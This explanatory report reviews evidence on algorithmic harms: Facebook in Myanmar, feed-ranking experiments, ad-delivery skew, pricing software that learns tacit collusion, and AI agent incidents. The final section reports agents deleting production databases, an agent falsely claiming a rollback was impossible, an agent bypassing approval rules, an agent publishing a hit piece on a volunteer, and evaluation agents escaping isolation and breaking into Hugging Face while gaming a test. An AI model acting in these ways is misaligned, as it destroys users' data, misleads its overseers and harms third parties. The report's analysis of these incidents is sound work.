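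A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that the military was the main perpetrator, and called for senior officers to be investigated for genocide. It also found that the authorities had fostered a climate in which hate speech thrived. The mission called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and described its response as "slow and ineffective". It did not claim to know how much violence the posts had caused, but asked for an independent examination of that question and regretted that Facebook could not supply data on hate speech by country. The mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had gone further in March of that year, telling journalists that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018).

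Facebook paid the consultancy BSR to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, though BSR kept editorial control. For its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR visited Myanmar twice and consulted about 60 people there, as well as Facebook employees. BSR blamed a minority of users who exploited the platform to incite violence. Much of its advice concerned enforcing Facebook's content rules, but it also told the company to research how hate speech spread in Myanmar, which suggests that nobody had yet established what the ranking system contributed. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticized the assessment for avoiding the difficult questions the UN mission had raised.

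Facebook accepted part of the criticism. Warofka (2018), writing for the company in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, agreed that it "can and should do more". Facebook (2018) also reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people had already seen the posts or how many similar posts stayed up.

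Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concluded that the company's ranking algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" content that incited violence against the Rohingya, that the company had substantially contributed to the harm, and that it owed the survivors a remedy. This goes well beyond what the UN mission had concluded four years earlier. The claim about amplification is plausible, since hateful posts draw reactions and the system favoured posts that drew reactions. But no investigator could observe how the same posts would have spread in Myanmar under a different ranking, so nobody knows how much the algorithms added to their spread.

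The people who posted the incitement intended harm, so that part of the case was misuse. Facebook's system gave their posts a larger audience without being designed to cause harm, just as other traders' programs reacted to Sarao's false orders without being designed to help him. By March 2018, when Darusman made his accusation publicly, Facebook could no longer treat the danger as unforeseen.

### What people get and what they say they want

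In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether 806 American Twitter users liked the angry posts in their feeds. If they did, the feed was giving them what they wanted, even if it may have harmed others. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking system picked for each person. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data interface to collect the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order. Because everyone rated both, differences between participants cannot explain the results.

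The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and researchers often call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.) For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17. They said they liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had nonetheless found that the ranking system kept people on the site for longer.

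Ranking by stated preference would create a different problem. When Milli and colleagues reordered the roughly twenty tweets by whether each person said they wanted to see more like them, the feed became less angry and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets mostly avoided this problem, at least within such a small pool.

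### Experiments on attitudes

The largest project to test whether such feeds change people beyond the moment of reading took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave randomly chosen volunteers chronological feeds for three months. These people spent much less time on the platforms. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, uncivil content in their Facebook feeds fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Yet their affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters relative to one's own, did not change significantly.

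Two related experiments also found no effect on polarization. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes one that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The other removed reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had blamed for spreading anger. This reduced untrustworthy news in people's feeds but did not detectably change their attitudes.

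Meta's involvement is a reason for some caution. An outside observer whom the project had asked to judge its rigour said that Meta had "set the agenda", though he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) later pointed out a more specific problem. Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its normal feed around the election, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. The paper also found, in separate data, that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

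The normal feed was therefore probably safer than usual while researchers used it as the comparison. This casts doubt on the finding that ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources. It casts less doubt on the finding about polarization, although Bagchi and colleagues warn that other results might also have been different. The episode also indicates that Facebook could reduce the spread of bad information when it chose to. Facebook later withdrew the emergency measures.

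A more targeted change did affect how people felt. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the feeds of X (formerly Twitter) users in summer 2024, without X's cooperation. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged those with at least four. After three days with normal feeds, some participants saw far fewer flagged posts for a week and others saw more. Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer flagged posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did.

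Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization, but the true effect of seeing fewer such posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. Effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys within the feed but were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. The experiment did not compare X's ranking with an alternative such as a chronological feed. Together with the findings of Milli and colleagues, it supports a two-step account in which engagement ranking selects more hostile posts and those posts make people colder towards their opponents, but no single experiment has demonstrated both steps.

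*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension either applied one of five alternative rankings to each person's feed or left it unchanged. One ranking favoured posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party by 1.5 degrees. The effect on the wider polarization index was only 0.027 standard deviations, and the trial detected no effect on support for political violence.

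The alternative rankings reduced daily time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. The X result weakens the argument that a platform needs a divisive ranking to keep people engaged, although companies care about more than time on the site. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the altered feeds, especially with the added news, so a feed that is better for politics may be less pleasant to read.

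### How much users choose for themselves

Many people feared that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" towards extreme videos. Researchers can test this with automated accounts that watch a chosen type of video, follow the recommendations, and record where they lead. An automated account has no preferences, so its path reflects the recommendations and the researcher's rule for choosing among them. For the same reason, researchers can't use it to learn what a real viewer would click on.

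Studies of real viewers have mostly weakened the rabbit-hole theory. Milli and colleagues cite research, including a 2023 study by Chen, Nyhan and others, that found people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a literature review, similarly describes echo chambers as smaller online than offline. It also mentions a field experiment on Twitter in which seeing posts by opinion leaders from the other party increased polarization, so exposure to opposing views does not reliably reduce it.

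But a subscription is not purely the user's own choice if an algorithm introduced the user to the channel. In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the ranking off for those who had previously used it had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

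A shift towards conservative opinions is not in itself a harm, and the experiment could not establish whether anyone at X wanted it. Gauthier and colleagues note an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the platform. Their own experiment found no effect on affective polarization in either direction.

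### Why the results clash

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after reading each tweet, while Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes weeks or months later. A tweet can make someone angry in the moment without changing their attitudes months later. The interventions also differed. A chronological feed removes some insults but adds political posts and untrustworthy news, so its effects may partly cancel out, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they expected to matter. And if a ranking's influence persists through the accounts people follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found, an experiment that turns the ranking off won't measure that influence.

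The short length of the trials is a weaker explanation. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that three months may be too short to undo years of exposure. But if effects simply built up over time, the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues might have produced a larger shift than the one-week experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, and it did not. The comparison is rough, because the longer trial used different rankings and could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

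All of these experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of each platform's users, so they miss any effect that ranking has on users by changing what other people post. Suppose a ranking system leads a party to make 80 per cent of its posts negative instead of 50. Volunteers who follow that party see these more negative posts whether they are in the chronological-feed group or the control group. Comparing the two groups would show no difference, even if the ranking has made politics nastier for both.

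Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than their trial did, because politicians and publishers would adapt to the new incentives. The internal reports from Poland and Spain make this plausible. Adaptation could also work against the change, since people who learned to write for one ranking formula could learn to fake compassion for another that rewards it. To measure these effects, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole regions or countries at a time and publish the changes, which companies rarely do. All these experiments also took place in the United States, where people have many other sources of news, whereas the UN mission found that Facebook was the internet for most users in Myanmar.

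## Advertising and pricing algorithms: where field data and simulations meet

Outsiders can test an advertising system more easily than a news feed, because anyone can buy an ad and the platform reports roughly who saw it. Researchers have used such tests to show that ads for jobs and housing can reach lopsided audiences that the advertiser did not choose. Pricing software is harder to study because firms rarely disclose what they use, so economists have built simulated markets and then looked for similar patterns in real prices.

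### A careers ad that reached more men

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a maximum price per click, and lets the platform decide who within that audience sees the ad. Each time someone loads a page, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers targeting that person, based on their bids and how likely the person is to respond to each ad.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) tested this process with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the same plain ad in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to adults of both sexes. Facebook showed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, a difference of 28 per cent. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45 per cent.

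Women who saw the ad clicked on it slightly more often than men did, 0.167 per cent of the time against 0.131 per cent, and women used Facebook at least as actively. Lack of interest therefore does not explain why the ad reached fewer women. Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the system had picked up local prejudice. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached did not differ detectably between countries where women had more education, employment or legal equality and countries where they had less.

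Lambrecht and Tucker's preferred explanation is that ads cost more to show to women. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about five cents more per click for women than for men, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. The difference was clearest between the ages of 25 and 44. Data from an online retailer suggest that shops can afford to pay more to reach women because women who click on an ad are more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket. A careers website that sets the same maximum bid for everyone will then lose more of the auctions for women. Lambrecht and Tucker call this evidence suggestive because they could not see the algorithm or other advertisers' bids.

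If they are right, the skew came from the interaction of three goals. The website's owners wanted to reach everybody, the shops' owners wanted customers, and the platform's software was designed to spend each budget efficiently. (A later section discusses such structural harms as a class.) Publishing the code would not have warned anyone, because readers would have found only what looked like a sensible effort to keep costs down.

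The obvious way to correct this accidental discrimination was to run one campaign for men and another for women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected the ad because its rules against deliberate job discrimination barred advertisers from excluding either sex.

### What the platform predicted from a picture

Cost cannot explain everything. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook ads for eleven kinds of job and ran them for 24 hours with the same budget, bidding strategy and target audience. Because the ads ran at the same time, they all faced the same competition from other advertisers. They differed only in their content and the pages they linked to.

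The audiences differed widely. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for ads for lumber industry jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs. Facebook does not report the race of an ad's viewers, so Ali and colleagues estimated it by building audiences from public voter records. In a similar test of housing ads, the estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27 per cent for luxury rentals to 49 per cent for cheap houses for sale.

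To find the source of the skew, the researchers made pictures that were 98 per cent transparent. A human saw a white square, but the file contained an image that was stereotypically of interest to men or to women. When the ads targeted all US users, the invisible "male" pictures reached a noticeably more male audience than the invisible "female" ones. Viewers couldn't see the pictures, so their reactions could not have caused the difference. Facebook's software had apparently classified each image and predicted who would find it relevant before anyone had responded.

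Ali and colleagues also found support for the cost explanation. Ads with very low budgets reached audiences that were over 55 per cent male, while identical ads with high budgets reached audiences that were under 45 per cent male. So at least two mechanisms were at work, and both could harm the delivery of a careers ad.

These experiments cover only the researchers' own ads, and Ali and colleagues say that other lumber ads might reach different people. The experiments also measured who saw an ad, not who applied for a job or got one. Someone who misses one ad may hear of the job elsewhere. Harm is more likely if the same prediction keeps a whole category of openings out of a person's feed for years, and that person would have no way of noticing.

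### Meta's settlement, and a new proxy

The US housing department sued Facebook over housing ads in 2019, and the company replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. After Ali and colleagues published their results that April, Facebook could no longer treat the problem as hypothetical.

In June 2022 the company, by then called Meta, settled another federal lawsuit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the case as the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed. Meta also agreed to stop using one of its audience tools for housing ads and to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System.

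This system compares the people eligible to see a housing ad with the people who saw it. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40 per cent of the showings and women 60, the variance is half the sum of the two differences, (0.10 + 0.10) / 2, or 10 per cent. When the variance grows, the system changes the advertiser's bids to shift the ad towards the group seeing too little of it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had until the end of 2023 to reduce variance to 10 per cent or less by sex for 91.7 per cent of the covered ads, and by estimated race for 81 per cent. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026.

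In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the correction from outside Meta. Korolova worked on both this study and the 2019 one. The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one ad in each pair as housing, which should switch the correction on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, racial variance was above 10 per cent without the correction and below 10 per cent with it. This result follows partly from the method, because the researchers could not see Meta's target and estimated it from the average audience of the corrected ads.

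Their findings on cost don't have this weakness. The corrected ads reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02 per cent more. For an ad that normally went mostly to Black women, both groups saw less of it in four of six comparisons once the correction was on, and equality improved because the better-served group lost more. Imana and colleagues tried splitting the advertiser's budget instead, and this reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did, so fairness didn't require the loss.

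The settlement also created a proxy objective, because its variance measure counts how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it. If a hundred men each see an ad once and one woman sees it a hundred times, the variance is zero. Nothing suggests that Meta intended this result.

Meta voluntarily extended the correction to job and credit ads, although a court held it to a numerical target only for housing ads. The correction seems to do much less for job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the ad as housing, its audience was 43 to 44 per cent Black, compared with 60 to 65 per cent normally. When they labelled it as employment or credit, its audience was 55 to 60 per cent Black.

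### Two programs that learn not to compete

The careers website lost auctions because other advertisers competed hard for the same women, whereas the worry with pricing software is that competition stops. Rivals can keep prices high for customers without an agreement if each refrains from cutting its price because it expects the other to retaliate. Economists call this tacit collusion.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether pricing software could learn to collude on its own. They simulated a market with two firms, where each firm's price was set by a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error. In every round, each program chose one of 15 prices at the same time as the other, then received the resulting profit. Each program's memory held only the two prices from the previous round, so there were 15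 × 15 = 225 possible situations.

For each situation, the program keeps an estimate of what each of the 15 prices is worth, 3,375 estimates in all. An estimate covers the profit from this round and all later ones, with each later round counting for 5 per cent less than the one before. After every round the program updates the estimate it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

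Here α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the main experiment. At first the programs pick prices at random, but over time they increasingly pick the price with the highest estimate. They cannot exchange messages, and nobody tells them anything about the market or instructs them to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

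Suppose each firm would earn 20 per round under ordinary competition and 30 if the two set prices as a single monopolist would. If each earns 28.5, then Δ = (28.5 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.85, so they have captured 85 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion could bring. Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90.

High prices alone would not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices could be profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut the other for a single round once prices had settled. The other program cut its price in the next round. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases prices returned to their earlier level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the first program ended up worse off for having cut its price.

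A program using the update formula can learn this without any concept of retaliation. With the invented figures above, holding the price steady is worth 28.5 / 0.05 = 570. Suppose undercutting earns 36 at once but starts a price war, in which the highest estimated value of any available price is 540. Undercutting is then worth 36 + 0.95 × 540 = 549, nearly 4 per cent less. In the simulations, the loss was typically 3 to 4 per cent. After enough trials, the table contains the lower value for undercutting, and the program stops cutting its price.

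Further runs showed when this breaks down.

| Simulated market | Profit gain (Δ) |
|---|---|
| Two firms, main experiment | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Two firms, demand varying strongly at random | 0.70 |
| Two firms, programs that care little about later profit | 0.16 |

The last row matters most for interpreting the results. When the programs gave little weight to future profits, the prospect of a price war did little to deter price cuts, and most of the extra profit disappeared. (The limit to 15 fixed prices could account for a gain of about 0.12 even between competing firms.) Most of the extra profit also disappeared when the programs had no memory and so could not react to a price cut. This is good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept prices up.

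### Is the simulation too slow or too artificial?

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about eight years if a shop changed its prices every five minutes. Few managers would accept random prices for even the first week.

Calvano and colleagues accept that the speed of learning is an open issue, but give two reasons not to dismiss the result: profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and firms can train software in a simulation before using it. To test how well such training carries over, they paired trained programs with new opponents. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what each program had learned applied only to its old opponent. Δ then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

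The market was also artificial in that both firms used the same kind of program and neither had private cost shocks, which could make a price cut that only reflects lower costs look like an attempt to undercut the rival. How much this matters depends on which programs real firms use, and little is known about that. Calvano and colleagues cite a finding that more than a third of the sellers of some 1,600 best-selling Amazon products had automated their prices by 2015, but many pricing programs follow fixed rules and do not learn.

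Language models weaken the objection about speed. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studied them as price-setters. A language model doesn't need the hundreds of thousands of rounds that a Q-learning program takes to discover the consequences of a price war by trial and error, because its training data includes descriptions of price wars.

Language models may also find other ways to avoid competing. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which simulated firms run by language models sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. Although the models could not communicate directly, they could remember earlier rounds, and they divided the market, with each firm specialising in different products. *Institutional AI* set out to replicate that experiment. It also reports newer work in which a platform and its sellers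 separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants. In that case, the third parties are the customers, whose own assistants served them poorly.

These are still small, invented markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which competing firms use different models, one of the cases that Calvano and colleagues did not cover.

### German petrol stations

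Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this to study whether the software affected real margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread. Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software just when its business was changing for other reasons. To reduce this problem, the researchers relied on whether a brand's headquarters had adopted the software, which depends less on conditions at any one station.

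In an early version of their paper, released in 2020, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose by 9 per cent on average, but only at stations with local competition. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, and rose by 28 per cent if both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that would be slightly more than 2 cents. The estimates vary between versions, but the pattern is the same. A later version, which Harrington (2024) quotes, extends it to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

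This pattern is hard to explain by better demand forecasting alone, which should also help a station with no competitors, or one whose only rival still sets prices by hand. The results fit the simulations well, since retaliation needs a program on each side. But they do not show what the programs were doing, because nobody could force a German petrol station to undercut its neighbour and watch the response, as Calvano and colleagues did with their programs.

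The software supplier's design may also explain the high prices. Harrington notes that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If two stations with the same supplier both charged high prices, the cause might be the supplier's design or programs that had learned to avoid a price war. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an article based on the same study, Clark and Ershov (2023) raise the possibility that such a supplier could act as the hub in a hub-and-spoke arrangement among competing firms.

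### A law that looks for an agreement

Competition law typically prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices. It is more lenient about tacit collusion, partly because economists and regulators have thought it very hard for people to achieve. The programs in the simulations colluded tacitly without messages, meetings or any instruction to cooperate, so an investigator would find only that each of the two firms had set its software to earn money.

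Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the software and test it in a replica of the market, which is impossible with a human sales manager. But in their own simulations, coordination largely disappeared when a program was paired with a new opponent, so an authority that tested one firm's program alone might find little wrong with it. It would need both programs as they were after months of competing with each other. Even then, the remedy is unclear, because an order to ignore a rival's prices would also prevent a firm from undercutting them.

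The case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, concerns a different mechanism. The central complaint is that competing landlords gave private data to a shared system, which then advised each of them on what to charge. Such an arrangement leaves contracts and data transfers that a court can examine. It also involves more human choice, because somebody decided to pool the data, even if an individual landlord only wanted a convenient way to set rents.

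Whether such software harms tenants is also in dispute. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, summarises its defenders' arguments. They cite some evidence suggesting that it makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower rents in a downturn. They also cite some theoretical models in which better forecasts tempt cartel members to break their agreement when they expect high demand.

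A ban on pooling private data would address the conduct alleged against RealPage but would not affect the programs that Calvano and colleagues built, whose only input was each other's past prices. Real sellers can often get such prices easily. Amazon, for example, has let a seller's software look up the current and past prices of any product. It is uncertain whether such a ban would have lowered margins at the German petrol stations, because researchers cannot use the price data to distinguish learned coordination from the influence of a common supplier.

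## AI agents that overstepped their tasks: case reports and incident counts

An AI agent with access to a company's servers can do almost anything an employee could do from a keyboard, so it can cause many more kinds of harm than a pricing program, which can only choose a price. The harm is also often easier to trace, because the operator usually has a log of the commands the agent ran. But outsiders rarely see that log, so they depend on accounts from people who lost data, sell the software or have some other stake in who is blamed.

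### Two deleted databases

Replit sells a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin had spent nine days using Replit to build a web app for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent could change the live database as well as the code, because Replit did not yet automatically give each app a separate database for development. Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, but when he came back to the project, he found that the agent had deleted the database.

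The task did not require this. When Lemkin pressed the agent for a reason, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. It also told him, falsely, that he could not undo the damage with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state. Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work", and The Stack quotes a description of the feature as covering database changes. Accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on whether Lemkin or Replit recovered it.

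The deletion is well established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "unacceptable" despite having a strong incentive to deny it. Fortune (2025) reports that Masad promised automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot change the code.

A similar deletion in April 2026 harmed people who had never used the agent. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a login credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway,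 the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

The agent deleted the volume using an access token, a kind of password for software, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live data along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but the firms no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

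Crane published this account about 30 hours after the deletion, before anyone knew whether the missing data still existed. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company recovered the database and PocketOS got all its data back. Railway had kept separate disaster backups. The remaining harm was therefore a chaotic weekend for a number of small businesses, much less than the loss Crane first reported.

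Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token can do everything, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but the creation process made it too easy to pick the broadest. Each had an interest in the answer, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting its own tools for AI agents. Either way, PocketOS had unintentionally given its agent the means to delete live data. Both agree that nobody told the agent to delete anything. Railway has since made all such deletions reversible for 48 hours.

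### What a "confession" is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent's on-the-record statement, and the description of it as a written confession did a lot to spread the story.

A language model asked to explain an error will produce a plausible explanation from the conversation. The explanation may be right, since a wrong guess about the staging environment would account for what happened. But the Replit agent was just as definite when it wrongly said that a rollback could not work, so an agent's confidence does not show that it is right. Railway confirms that the deletion request reached its servers, which is stronger evidence.

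One detail in the reply is still useful because a person could check it. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asks for them, which Crane reports is consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. If so, the agent had an explicit instruction that covered the case and could repeat it afterwards, yet it deleted the volume. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, by contrast, the robot broke the vase because nobody had mentioned it.

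### Amazon's Kiro and a dispute about the cause

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, stopped working in a region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported two months later that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four unnamed sources said that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had concluded the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access, so it bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes.

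Amazon published a rebuttal that attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, an Amazon spokesperson also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". In a statement in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, the company said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

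These accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Kiro was able to delete the environment because of its access settings, but those settings do not explain why it chose deletion as a way to fix a bug, and Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that it did. As Amazon points out, an engineer with the same access could have done the same damage, but a conventional tool would have done it only on someone's command.

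Neither side is disinterested. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, and nobody outside the Financial Times can question the newspaper's sources. One of them, a senior AWS employee, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", which would mean Amazon had taken a known risk. The employee was counting a second outage, which Amazon first called "entirely false" and then said had happened in a part of the company outside AWS. Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to live systems, which might prevent harmful actions by an agent as well as mistakes by an engineer.

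### The agent that attacked a volunteer

The harm in these cases was lost data or service, which engineers could restore. In February 2026 an agent instead damaged the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Coding agents had flooded the project with poor contributions, so it adopted a rule that a human who understands the change must vouch for any new code. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's explanation of the rule.

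An AI agent with an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a minor change to make the code run faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own AI agents. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him (Willison, 2026). PC Gamer quotes Shambaugh as writing that the post accused him of prejudice and that the agent had searched the internet for personal information to use against him. The agent later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

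For some days nobody knew who ran the agent. Its operator then came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The Decoder reports that the operator claims not to have ordered the post or read it before it appeared.

That claim rests on the word of one anonymous person. If the operator told the agent to attack Shambaugh, the case was misuse rather than an unintended harm. Checking the claim would be hard. According to Shambaugh's follow-up post (copy held by Longterm Wiki), the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then began deleting the machine the agent had run on.

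Even if the operator's account is true, it covers only the first post. The agent kept running for six more days, and the operator has not explained why. If the operator had seen the post by then, they could no longer call the agent's conduct a surprise. The operator had put the agent on an isolated machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's private data but did not protect the strangers whose work the agent was commenting on.

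### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into an assigned piece of software inside a closed environment and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI ran the test without the full safeguards of its public products because it wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities.

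Some of the tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

Three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, then went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

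The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many had already obtained the right flag by a shortcut, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions online, whereas METR thinks the agents were less interested in stealing answers, but on either account this was specification gaming on a very large scale.

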